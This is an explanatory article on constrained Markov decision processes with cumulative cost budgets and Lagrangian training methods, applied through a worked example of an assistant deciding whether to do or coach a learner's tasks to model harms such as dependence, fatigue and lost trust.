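# Constrained Markov decision processes with cumulative cost budgets as a model of accumulating harm

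## Constrained decision processes and harms that build up

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions. An agent chooses one action after another and tries to collect as much reward as it can while keeping the total of a separate cost within a fixed budget. The model comes from engineering, where the cost might be delay or lost traffic in a network. It is now the usual way to state problems in safe reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward under safety limits.

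Some harms to people also seem to add up over time. Someone who uses an AI system every day may grow tired of its prompts, stop believing its answers or lose the ability to work without it, without any single day being the cause. A budget on the total is an obvious way to try to control these harms, but how well it fits them depends on what the model adds up.

### The model

An ordinary, unconstrained Markov decision process runs in steps. At each step the agent observes a state, a description of the current situation, and picks an action. It then receives a reward, a numerical score for what just happened, and the situation moves to a new state. Under the "Markov" condition, the probabilities of the possible new states depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters for the future.

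A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The interaction may be divided into episodes, which are bounded stretches after which the cumulative total restarts. A lifetime is the whole relationship with one user.

The constrained version adds a cost signal, a number charged at each step for the harm attributed to that step and kept apart from the reward. Write r(s, a) for the reward and c(s, a) for the cost of taking action a in state s, and d for the budget. The problem is then to find the policy that solves

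maximise E[ Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, the sums run over all the steps, and E is the expected value, the average over everything that chance decides. A designer who worries about several harms can give each its own cost signal and its own budget.

Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) set out the general theory for a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delay and loss low while raising throughput. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) summarises his result that a CMDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that does not change over time, though the policy may have to randomise between actions to use the budget exactly. Varagapriya's *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models*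 (2025) gives the example of a factory owner who decides at each interval whether to repair a machine, and wants the lowest total working cost that keeps the total opportunity cost under a limit. It is uncontroversial that the costs add up in cases like these, because lost messages can be counted and money can be summed.

### An assistant and a learner

For example, an assistant might meet one learner for 30 sessions. The learner brings a task to each session, and the assistant either does it or coaches the learner through it. Doing the task earns a reward of 1, because the learner leaves with finished work, and has a cost of 1 unit of dependence. Coaching earns only 0.6, because it is slower and less welcome, but has no cost. The budget for all 30 sessions is 10 units.

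Without the budget, the assistant does all 30 tasks, because doing a task earns 1 and coaching earns only 0.6. This earns a reward of 30 and creates 30 units of dependence. With the budget, it can do only 10 tasks on average and has to coach in the other 20 sessions, for a reward of 10 + 20 × 0.6 = 22. Counting is enough to solve this example, but larger problems usually need Lagrange multipliers, which are weights that set how much reward to subtract for each unit of harm.

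The expected totals don't depend on which 10 sessions the assistant picks. It could do the first 10 tasks and then coach, coach for 20 sessions and then do the last 10 tasks, or do each task with probability one third. Each of these policies has an expected reward of 22 and an expected cost of 10. A teacher would probably care a good deal about which one the assistant followed. The policies are equal in the model because the tenth task has the same cost as the first, and because the state doesn't record how dependent the learner already is. Both are modelling choices made here for simplicity.

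The example also assumes that some policy can meet the budget. Coaching has zero cost, so the assistant can always fall back on it. If each coaching session had a cost of 0.5 units, 30 sessions of pure coaching would total 15, and no policy would satisfy a budget of 10. Kushwaha and colleagues state the same assumption for the general problem, that at least one policy must respect the limits. This is a real restriction when any use of a system, however careful, causes some harm.

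Most textbook versions also include a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the reward and cost at step t by γᵗ so that later steps count for less. Discounting reward expresses a preference for sooner over later and keeps sums over endless horizons finite. Discounting a harm that builds up, however, can make the constraint ineffective. Suppose γ is 0.9 for the cost in the learner's case. Thirty tasks in a row then cost 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which comes to about 9.6, so the assistant can do every task and stay within a budget of 10. It could continue for a thousand sessions, because the discounted sum never exceeds 10.

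Papers differ in how they discount rewards and costs. Kushwaha and colleagues apply one discount factor to both. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which applies a CMDP to human fatigue, gives each cost its own discount factor. The learner's example has no discounting, so a unit of dependence in session 30 counts as much as one in session 1.

### Why a limit on each step is not enough

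Fatigue here means weariness from repeated demands on a person's attention. A tired user skims, clicks through warnings or stops answering. Lost trust means that the user is less willing to rely on a system after it has failed. This can outlast the faults that caused it, so that the user ignores good advice as well. Dependence means that a person has become less able, or less willing, to manage without the system.

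In all of these cases, each step on its own looks harmless. One reminder takes a few seconds, and one wrong answer about a train time is an annoyance. If an assistant writes one paragraph for a learner, the effect on the learner's ability would be too small to measure the next morning. A reviewer who inspects the interactions one at a time could approve them all and miss the cumulative harm.

A rule that limits each step has the same problem. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to write a safety constraint. A limit on expected cumulative cost is among the most popular, and three of the others set a limit that the agent must respect at every step. In the learner's case, a fixed per-session limit of 1 unit or more allows all 30 tasks. Any limit below 1 rules out every task, and the reward falls to 18. So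 no fixed limit produces the policy that the budget allows, with 10 tasks and 20 sessions of coaching.

Tomashevskiy (2026) proves the general version of this in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*. If every step stays within its own limit, the total stays within the sum of the limits, which for the learner is 30 × 1 = 30. A per-step rule does better only when it keeps track of the total. Tomashevskiy's method divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps and blocks any action whose cost is above the result. It also tightens the limit when the surroundings look risky, which the learner's case leaves out. For the learner, the limit starts at 10/30, so the assistant coaches. The limit gradually rises as the sessions run out, reaches 1 when about ten are left, and lets the assistant do the remaining tasks.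 The total ends close to 10, though coaching first and doing the tasks for the learner at the end is an odd order for a course of study.

Tomashevskiy makes the opposite complaint about cumulative budgets. In simulated driving, a policy can keep its average cost low and still produce a short burst of dangerous manoeuvres, one of which may end in a crash. Adding his per-step filter to an already trained driving policy cut the average collision rate across four simulated environments from 0.0822 to 0.0069. Kushwaha and colleagues make the same point about a robot arm, where exceeding a torque limit even once can ruin the hardware. So a cumulative budget is the wrong tool for harms that happen all at once, and a designer worried about both sudden and accumulating harms needs both per-step and cumulative limits.

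A cumulative budget has a limitation too, because the CMDP doesn't discover that harm builds up. Somebody has to put that knowledge into the cost signal beforehand. If each step had zero cost, the sum would be zero and no budget would ever bind. The budget works in the learner's case only because somebody has already decided that doing one task costs 1 unit, although no one can see any damage after one task.

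### A proposal for emotional and ethical harm

Most work on safe reinforcement learning concerns physical dangers such as collisions. In *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, Keerthana and Gupta (2025) propose applying the same model to non-physical harms. They consider behavioural health systems that choose supportive messages or exercises for users such as people with depression or in recovery from addiction. They argue that a system that maximises short-term engagement may make vulnerable users worse off or erode their trust.

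Their framework, Responsible Reinforcement Learning, specifies each part of a CMDP. The state combines fairly fixed facts about the user, the history of engagement, and an estimate of the user's emotional condition, which a separate program infers from signals such as the wording of messages or tone of voice. The reward is for engagement and for sticking to a programme. The cost is for "ethical or emotional violations", and the budget d limits the agent's expected total cost. Keerthana and Gupta describe d as a tolerance that is fixed in advance and depends on the domain and the use. In behavioural health, it might represent how many emotionally inappropriate recommendations or clinically unsafe actions, or how much distress, the designers will accept.

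The paper states about as directly as possible the idea that a harm budget can govern a relationship with a user, but it offers very little evidence that the idea works. Its worked example has two emotional states (neutral and emotional) and two actions (engage and disengage), but it uses symbols instead of numbers and is left unsolved. A section on experiments describes synthetic users, several simpler policies for comparison, and the measures that a study might report. It contains no results, although the conclusion mentions "our experiments". Keerthana and Gupta acknowledge some of these gaps. They call the design conceptual and note that a proof that the policy stays within the limit with high probability would significantly strengthen the contribution.

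The formulation is also muddled. The paper gives explicit control of ethical boundaries as one of three reasons for choosing a CMDP, but its reward already includes a penalty for safety violations, weighted alongside engagement and emotional fit, and it adds the constraint separately. The same violation can therefore count twice, once through a weight and once through the budget. Designers have to choose the weights as well as d, although much of the appeal of a separate budget is that it spares them from deciding how much engagement a moment of distress is worth. The paper suggests ways to choose the weights, such as comparing the best available trade-offs, but offers no comparable method for d. Since adjusting d does tune the balance between engagement and safety, as the paper says, the chosen value needs a justification.

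More important for harms that build up, the paper takes for granted that harm can be measured by adding up violations. That may be fair for inappropriate messages, which can be counted. It's much less clear for distress or lost trust, where the fifth bad message may matter more than the first, or may hardly matter because the user has stopped reading.

### What the fit depends on

The answers to three questions determine whether a cumulative budget is a good model of fatigue, lost trust or dependence, and the learner's example assumes those answers without justifying them.

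- Is the harm a sum? The example charges 1 unit for each task, whatever happened in the sessions before. Real dependence might level off, appear suddenly after some number of tasks, or fade during a month of coaching. People also mean several different things by accumulated harm, and only some of them are totals.
- Can anyone measure it? No instrument reads off units of dependence at the end of a session. The designer has to infer the harm from surveys, from behaviour or from how the learner does later without help, and then assign it to particular steps.
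- Who sets the limit, and against what comparison? Ten units is an arbitrary figure. A learner, a school and the company that sells the assistant might each choose a different one, and each might have a different alternative in mind, such as last year's version of the assistant or no assistant at all.

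## Lagrangian methods and the price of a unit of harm

Even when a harm is a sum of per-step costs, a designer still has to find the best policy within the budget. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can't do this directly, because they maximise a single number. The usual solution is to subtract λ units of reward for each unit of cost, and to adjust λ during training until the total cost fits the budget.

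### From a budget to a price

Write J_r(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π, and J_c(π) for its expected total cost. The Lagrangian combines them into one objective:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The weight λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which can't be negative. The term in brackets is the amount by which the policy exceeds the budget d.

To see how this formula enforces the budget, imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy overspends, the opponent can raise λ without limit and push L towards minus infinity. If the policy is within budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, and L is just the reward. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the best policy within the budget. It solves

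max over π of [ min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ) ]

Algorithms usually work in the opposite order. They fix λ, find the policy that maximises L, and then look for the λ that makes this maximum as small as possible:

min over λ ≥ 0 of [ max over π of L(π, λ) ]

This is the dual problem. It's convenient because, for a fixed λ, the inner step is an ordinary Markov decision process with reward r − λc, which standard methods can solve. The dual value is never below the true optimum because, for every λ, a policy within budget has L at least as large as its reward. It may be higher, and the difference is the duality gap.

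In the learner's case, doing a task is worth 1 − λ after paying for the cost, and coaching is worth 0.6. With 30 sessions and a budget of 10, the inner maximum is

30 × max(1 − λ, 0.6) + 10λ

Below λ = 0.4, the assistant does every task, and the expression equals 30 − 20λ, which falls as λ rises. Above 0.4, it coaches every time, and the expression equals 18 + 10λ, which rises with λ. The minimum is 22, at λ* = 0.4. This equals the reward we counted for 10 tasks and 20 coaching sessions, so there is no duality gap.

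### Visit counts and the missing gap

The agreement arises because a CMDP with finitely many states is a linear programme. A policy can be described by its occupancy measure x(s, a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s. Total reward is then Σ r(s, a) x(s, a) and total cost is Σ c(s, a) x(s, a). The expected visits to each state must also equal the expected arrivals there. All of these relations are linear in x. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains how to recover the policy from the solution by dividing the visits to each state-action pair by the visits to the state.

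The learner's problem has only two counts, tasks done and sessions coached. They add up to 30, and tasks done can't exceed 10. The best solution is 10 tasks done and 20 sessions coached, which gives the policy of doing each task with probability 10/30, or one third.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove the general result for discounted problems in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. Total reward is not a concave function of the action probabilities, so the usual theorems of convex optimisation don't apply directly. The proof uses occupancy measures (visit counts) instead. For any two policies, some third policy has exactly the average of their visit counts, and therefore the average of their rewards and the average of their costs. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the budget. This makes the duality gap zero, provided that rewards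 are bounded and that some policy keeps its cost strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). The assistant can meet Slater's condition by coaching every time.

If no policy can meet the budget, λ does not converge. In the earlier variant where coaching also has a cost, every round of training ends at least 5 units over budget, so λ keeps rising.

The theorem has two limits that matter for slow harms. Real systems represent policies with neural networks, which only approximate the ideal policy. Paternain and colleagues show that an approximation error of ε in the action probabilities can grow to at most ε/(1 − γ) in the discounted visit counts. This bound is 10ε when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and 100ε when it is 0.99, so it is weakest over the long horizons on which harm accumulates. The theorem also assumes one fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization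 for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the designer wants the best worst-case result over a range of probabilities, and the duality gap is not zero. A designer who doesn't know how learners respond to help might well want such a worst-case guarantee.

### Why the right price may not give the right policy

A zero gap means that the dual problem gives the correct reward, 22, but maximising L with λ = 0.4 may not give the correct policy. Doing all 30 tasks gives L = 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 22, and coaching every time gives L = 18 + 0.4 × 10 = 22. Every policy in between also scores 22, so an algorithm that returns any maximiser could return the policy with 30 units of dependence.

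Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that a CMDP can be solved by finding the correct λ and solving the resulting ordinary Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, so if the belief were true, the CMDP would have one too. But some CMDPs have only optimal policies that randomise. Szepesvári cites a result from Altman's book that a finite CMDP with n constraints has an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states, so little randomness is needed.

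The learner's assistant can avoid randomising if its state includes the session number, because it can do ten tasks and then coach. With a budget of 10.5, it would still need to decide at random whether to do one more task. Szepesvári points out that random decisions are hard to explain or account for. A school might reasonably object to them.

Other fixed weights don't help. At 0.39 the assistant does every task, and at 0.41 it does none. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and is otherwise rewarded for being in a place between them. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the middle, which leaves too little for the two regions. If either weight is above 1, it stays permanently in the region with the larger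 weight. If both equal 1, all policies score the same.

Szepesvári takes this as evidence against the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's claim that maximising the expected sum of one reward signal can capture every goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues later set out to specify the conditions goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold. In practice, a penalty weight on harm and a harm budget are therefore different instructions, even when the weight is the correct price.

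The switch at 0.4 is sudden partly because all 30 sessions in the example are identical. Suppose instead that the gain from doing a task rather than coaching is spread evenly between 0 and 0.8. The assistant then does only the tasks whose gain exceeds λ. A budget of 10 corresponds to a λ of about 0.53, and an error of 0.05 in λ changes the total by about two tasks. If someone could find the right fixed weight, it would be a tolerable substitute for the budget in this case.

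### What the price means

At the optimum, λ* is the extra reward from one more unit of budget. In the original example, the best reward for a budget d between 0 and 30 is 18 + 0.4d. Raising the budget from 10 to 11 replaces one coaching session with one finished task and adds 0.4. Above 30 the budget no longer binds, and λ* is zero. When tasks differ, λ* falls as the budget grows, because the assistant uses the first units on the tasks where they add the most reward. It is about 0.53 at a budget of 10 and 0.27 at 20. Because λ* falls, the best reward is a concave function of the budget, as in the proof.

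A high λ means that staying within the limit sacrifices a lot of reward per unit of harm avoided, not necessarily that the harm is severe. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a "learned price of constraint violation", and this price depends on the reward as much as on the harm. If the company that runs the assistant decides that a finished task is worth 2 instead of 1, λ* rises from 0.4 to 1.4, even though the assistant still does 10 tasks and the learner is exactly as dependent as before.

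The multiplier also depends on the units of reward and cost, so it doesn't carry over from one setting to another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated environments. The largest multiplier that kept average reward above 75% of its unpenalised level was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

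### How training finds the price

In realistic problems, nobody knows λ* in advance, so the training procedure learns it along with the policy. One widely used method is PPO-Lagrangian, which builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that adjusts a neural network policy in small steps.

1. The current policy runs for a batch of episodes, and the system records the reward and the cost separately.
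2. Two further networks, the critics, learn to predict future totals from each state, one for reward and one for cost. Comparing the predictions with what happened gives two "advantages" for each action: A_r, how much more reward it led to than expected, and A_c, how much more cost.
3. PPO makes actions with a high A_r − λA_c more likely and the others less likely.
4. The system compares the average cost per episode with the budget and updates the multiplier:

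λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c − d))

Here α is a step size. λ rises when the cumulative cost exceeds the budget and falls when it is under budget, but never below zero. Separate critics are useful because λ changes in every round. A single critic trained on r − λc would be out of date after each change, while separate critics only need a new weight. *SGPC* (2026) describes the same alternation for algorithms that learn from stored experience, again with one critic for reward and one for cost.

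In the learner's case, suppose each round is a 30-session course with a new learner, the multiplier λ starts at 0, α is 0.015, and the assistant always adopts the best policy for the current λ.

| Round | λ | Tasks done | Overspend | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | +20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 30 | +20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0 | −10 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0 | −10 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 30 | +20 | 0.60 |

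From round 3 on, the assistant repeats a three-round cycle in which it only coaches two learners and then does every task for the third. The cycle averages 10 tasks and a reward of 22 per round, which is exactly right, but no single round uses the correct policy. A smaller α would keep λ closer to 0.4, but the assistant would still switch between doing all 30 tasks and doing none.

Real policies change gradually, which creates another kind of oscillation. Let p be the share of tasks that the assistant does. Gradient training changes p at a rate proportional to 12 − 30λ, while λ changes at a rate proportional to 30p − 10. Both rates are zero at the solution, p = 1/3 and λ = 0.4. Elsewhere, λ changes fastest when p is furthest from 1/3, and p changes fastest when λ is furthest from 0.4, so the system oscillates like a frictionless pendulum, with the cost and the price a quarter of a cycle apart.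 Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) observed the same quarter-cycle shift when training a simulated robot in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*.

Slowing one of the two updates doesn't resolve the problem, and researchers disagree about which one to slow. Paternain and colleagues describe algorithms that update the policy faster than λ, and Stooke and colleagues say that the convergence proofs have relied on this. Szepesvári argues that it "just cannot work" and that λ should be the faster one. In his simulation with one state and two actions, much like the learner's case, only the slower variable converged. When λ was slower, the policy kept swinging between its extremes. He adds that he has not seen a complete analysis of his own proposal. The disagreement narrows once we specify what has to converge, because with a slow λ, both λ and the average can converge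 to the right values without the algorithm ever producing a policy that a designer could stop at and deploy.

### Ways to steady the multiplier

Averaging is the simplest remedy in theory. The designer keeps the policies from many rounds and picks one at random for each new learner. In the example, one learner in three has everything done for them and the others get only coaching, so the average cost is 10. This leaves open whether the budget should hold for each learner separately. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that averaging the behaviour of several neural networks is different from averaging their parameters. In practice, the designer may therefore have to store the whole sequence of policies.

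Stooke and colleagues borrow from control engineering instead. The ordinary update adds up past excess cost, which engineers call integral control. Their PID method adds a proportional term, which responds to the current excess, and a derivative term, which responds to whether the cost is rising. They show that the ordinary update behaves like an oscillator whose damping comes from the curvature of the reward and the cost. In the learner's case both are linear in p, so the ordinary update has no damping, and the proportional term supplies it. The method may be harder to tune when there are several harms to limit. *LOCU* (2026) reports that, in a test with several constraints, PID control held costs steadily near their limits only in a narrow range of settings.

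Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids the feedback loop. It limits each update to a small "trust region" around the current policy, where predictions about the new policy are fairly reliable, and searches there for more reward without breaking the cost limit. Stooke and colleagues say it guarantees that the constraint is nearly satisfied at every iteration. They also note that it needs a slow search at each step, and that simpler Lagrangian methods did as well or better in a 2019 comparison. CPO may still have an advantage when the budget is tight. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested CPO and PPO-Lagrangian on six small problems with a cost limit of 0.5. On four of them, neither method converged within a million steps. On the other two, CPO slowly reached roughly the limit, while PPO-Lagrangian failed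 to converge. These results come from three runs each, so they're only suggestive.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose a remedy that makes use of the switching. They train one policy that takes λ as an input and learns the best response to each value of λ. When the trained policy is used, λ keeps changing according to how much cost the agent has accumulated. This is a form of state augmentation, which adds a variable to the state so that decisions can depend on it.

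For the learner, the trained policy would do the task when λ is below 0.4 and coach when it is above. Suppose λ starts at 0, rises by 0.30 after each task done, and falls by 0.15 after each coaching session. The assistant does the first two tasks, coaches twice, and from then on does every third task. This spreads the help over the course, but the assistant does 11 tasks in 30 sessions, one more than the budget allows. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the constraint holds with certainty as a long-run average, and that the average reward is close to optimal, but these results don't guarantee that the budget holds over 30 sessions.

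### Recent comparisons

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison among these works. It trained simulated robots in eight environments at three levels of difficulty, with ten runs per setting, and counted a method as safe if its final policy's average cost per episode was below 25. The winner in each environment was the safe method that earned the most reward.

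| Method | How it handles cost | Safe | Wins out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Learned multiplier | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | Trust region | 83% | 6 |
| PPO with PID | Multiplier under PID control | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows after violations | 71% | 8 |
| PPO with fixed penalty | Cost subtracted from reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPO | Ignores cost | 12% | 2 |

The plain multiplier was the safest method but rarely earned the most reward. The fixed penalty was safe in 88% of environments at the easiest level, 38% at the middle level and 25% at the hardest. This fits the argument that a fixed penalty doesn't enforce a limit, because the right penalty changes with the task.

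The rankings among the learned methods deserve less trust. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of vision-based tasks, reports nearly the reverse for PID control, which met the constraints consistently and usually beat the other methods, while the plain multiplier fluctuated too much to do so. Tuning also affects the rankings. In one CRAX environment, reducing a single PPO setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, ahead of FOCOPS. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a different control technique to the multiplier. The best results in the inventors' own tests were 74% fewer violations and 67% lower average cost. None of these benchmarks involves fatigue, trust or dependence, so they are evidence about the algorithms rather than about harm to people.

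### Who bears the cost of training

Once a Lagrangian method has converged to an optimal policy, it keeps the expected total cost within the budget, but the policies it used during training may have exceeded it. This excess rarely matters for simulated robots, and Tomilin and colleagues could train each one for 500 million steps. A designer without a trustworthy simulator of learners would have to train on real learners, and in the example the first two each receive 20 more units of dependence than the budget allows.

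The size of this early harm follows from the update rule. As long as λ never hits its floor of zero, it equals its starting value plus α times the total overspend so far. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore interpret the multiplier as a memory of the deficit. For λ to rise from 0 to 0.4, net overspend across learners must reach 0.4/α units. That is about 27 units when α is 0.015. With a more cautious-looking α of 0.0015, it is about 267, and the assistant does every task for the first 14 learners before it coaches anyone. Later rounds reduce the average overspend per learner but don't offset the total.

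Starting with a high λ causes the opposite error, in which the assistant coaches early learners more than the budget requires until λ falls. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, warns that a large starting value or learning rate risks low reward, while small ones risk breaking the constraint. If the early users are real people, starting too high is easier to defend than starting too low.

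A delay in measuring the harm makes the swings longer. Suppose the designer in the example learns the harm from each course one round late. The assistant then does every task for the first three learners instead of the first two, and only coaches the next five. After that, it settles into a repeating cycle in which it does every task for two learners and none for the next four. The long-run average is still 10 tasks per learner, so a designer who looked only at the average would miss the swings.

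## Four meanings of accumulated harm

Ten finished tasks use up the same amount of the learner's budget no matter when they happen. Whether this is a fault depends on what "accumulated harm" means. People use the phrase for at least four quantities, and a schedule that keeps one low can make another high.

An exposure is one action of the kind that can add to the harm, such as doing a task for the learner. Let xₜ be 1 if session t contains an exposure and 0 if it doesn't. The harm level hₜ is the amount of harm present in the person after session t. Over T sessions, the four quantities are:

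- Total exposure, Σ xₜ. An example is the number of times an app interrupts someone in a month.
- The final level, h_T. An example is how dependent a user is on the day a service closes.
- The peak level, max hₜ. An example is how exhausted a worker is in the worst week of a project.
- The summed level, Σ hₜ, which depends on both how bad the harm is and how long it lasts. An example is the months that a patient spends distrusting a clinic's advice, with the months of deep distrust counting for more.

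These quantities don't all have the same unit. Exposure is a number of events, the final and peak levels are amounts of harm, and the summed level is an amount of harm multiplied by time. The budget in the learner's example limits only exposure.

### Three ways to spend the same budget

To compare the four, the learner's example needs a rule for how dependence changes. Suppose that each finished task still adds one unit, but that a tenth of the existing dependence fades from one session to the next:

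hₜ = 0.9 hₜ₋₁ + xₜ, starting from h₀ = 0

The rate of 0.9 is invented, and real dependence may not fade so regularly. The assistant can use its ten tasks in the first ten sessions, in the last ten, or in every third session (3, 6, 9, ..., 30). All three schedules earn the same reward of 22.

Ten tasks in a row bring the level to 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹, or about 6.51. If the tasks come first, the 20 coaching sessions that follow multiply this by 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, leaving about 0.79. If they come last, the learner finishes at 6.51. On the every-third schedule, the level shrinks by a factor of 0.9³ = 0.729 between one task and the next, so after the tenth task it is 1 + 0.729 + 0.729² + … + 0.729⁹, or about 3.53.

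The summed level needs no session-by-session addition. Adding up the equation for h over all 30 sessions and rearranging gives

Σ hₜ = 10 × (tasks done) − 9 × (final level)

With ten tasks, this is 100 − 9h₃₀.

| Measure | First ten sessions | Last ten sessions | Every third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total exposure | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Final level | 0.79 | 6.51 | 3.53 |
| Peak level | 6.51 | 6.51 | 3.53 |
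| Summed level | 92.9 | 41.4 | 68.2 |

The final level is lowest when the assistant does the tasks first, the peak is lowest when it spreads them out, and the summed level is lowest when it does them last.

Under the formula, for a fixed number of tasks, lowering either the final or the summed level raises the other. Early tasks give the dependence time to fade, but the learner has some of it for most of the course. If the tasks come late, the learner has none for 20 sessions but is still dependent when the course ends.

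That conflict also depends on stopping the count at session 30. Suppose the learner never uses the assistant again and the dependence keeps fading at the same rate. The levels after the course then add 7.1 for the first-ten schedule, 58.6 for the last-ten schedule and 31.8 for the every-third schedule. All three totals come to 100, because each task adds 10 to the lifetime sum whenever it happens. So if the designer cares about the summed level over the learner's whole life, and dependence does fade at a constant rate, a limit of ten tasks is the right kind.

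### Levels in economics and psychology

Economists have long treated some slow effects as stocks, which rise with exposure and fall over time. In 1962, Nerlove and Arrow proposed that advertising builds a stock of "goodwill" towards a product, which loses a constant proportion of its value per unit of time. Demand depends on this stock, and so on past advertising as well as this year's. Grabowski (1977), in *The Effects of Advertising on Intraindustry Shifts in Demand*, writes this year's goodwill as this year's advertising plus what remains of last year's goodwill. With a depreciation rate of 0.1, this equation is the same as the learner's.

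Grabowski applied the model to cigarettes, soft drinks, cereals, beer and petrol, and found that advertising significantly affected current and future market shares in all of them except petrol. This supports the idea of a lasting effect more than the exact pattern of decay. He explains that the effect of each past year is usually too hard to estimate separately, because one year's advertising is closely correlated with the next. Assuming a constant rate of decay avoids this problem. A designer with a few months of user data would probably face the same difficulty and be tempted to make the same assumption.

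Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, give harmful habits the same structure. Past consumption builds a stock that wears off at a steady rate, and a harmful stock lowers both well-being and earnings. They apply the idea to addictions to work, television and other people as well as drugs. Their claim that addicts plan rationally is controversial, but the equation for the stock doesn't depend on it. Lifetime utility in the model is the discounted sum of well-being at every moment, so the harm is closest to the summed level.

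Psychologists have modelled trust in machines in a similar way. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and rated their trust after each trial. Trust grew slowly and dropped sharply when a pump failed. Lee and Moray modelled trust as a function of trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and any fault. Yang et al. point out that most studies instead give people a questionnaire at the end, although two people with the same trust at one moment may have reached it by different paths. A questionnaire at the end can measure only the final level, so someone who wants to limit the peak or the summed level needs repeated measurements.

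These precedents make it reasonable to model dependence or trust as a level, but they don't establish which feature of the level a designer should limit.

### What happens when each measure becomes the limit

The choice of measure matters more once an algorithm is maximising reward subject to a limit on it. Suppose the designer likes the every-third schedule and replaces the budget of ten tasks with a limit on one of the other measures, set to the value that schedule produces.

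If the limit is on the final level, the assistant does every task for the first 21 sessions and coaches for the last nine. Dependence rises to 8.91, then falls to 3.45 by the end. If the limit is on the summed level, the assistant coaches for 17 sessions and then does the last 13 tasks, and the learner ends with a dependence level of 7.46. A limit on the peak changes the schedule least. The assistant can do the first four tasks in a row and about one in three after that, for a total of 12.

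A CMDP can include these limits if its state contains the harm level. For the summed level, the cost at each step is h. For the final level, the only cost comes in the last session. The peak is harder to express as a sum of step costs, because today's level raises the peak only if it exceeds every earlier level. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the cost of a whole history is not always a sum of step costs, and that when it is one is a separate question.

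The peak can be split into per-step amounts. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds a record of the highest cost so far to the state. At each step, the method counts only the amount, if any, by which the current cost exceeds the record, and then updates the record. In the learner's first-ten schedule, where the cost is the harm level, these increases are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on for ten sessions, then zero once coaching begins, because the level never sets a new record. They add up to 6.51, which is the peak.

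Without such a record, the Lagrangian approach can fail. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows that a limit on the peak can leave a duality gap even in a problem with two states where some policy stays strictly within the limit. The paper's formula compares the cost in the current state with the expected peak from the next state onwards. This comparison isn't linear in the visit counts, so the argument for a zero gap doesn't apply. The result is compatible with the method of Zhao and colleagues, which restores a sum by enlarging the state.

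### Which meaning suits which harm

For fatigue, the peak is probably the best choice. A tired person usually recovers with rest, and much of the damage happens at the worst point, when an exhausted reviewer approves something dangerous or a user switches off every warning. But a limit on the peak treats one exhausting week and ten equally exhausting weeks as the same harm. If long stretches of tiredness are considered bad in themselves, the summed level is a better choice. If the concern is lost time rather than tiredness, the number of interruptions may be all that matters, and the plain budget fits.

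Lost trust seems closer to the summed level, because a user who distrusts a good system misses out on its advice for as long as the distrust lasts. Some experimental evidence supports measuring trust this way. Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017) found in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation* that the average area under the curve of trust over time captured trust across a person's whole experience with a system better than the usual questionnaire afterwards. For interactions of equal length, the average and the sum rank schedules in the same order. But this finding is about how to measure trust, and it doesn't show that every period of distrust is equally harmful.

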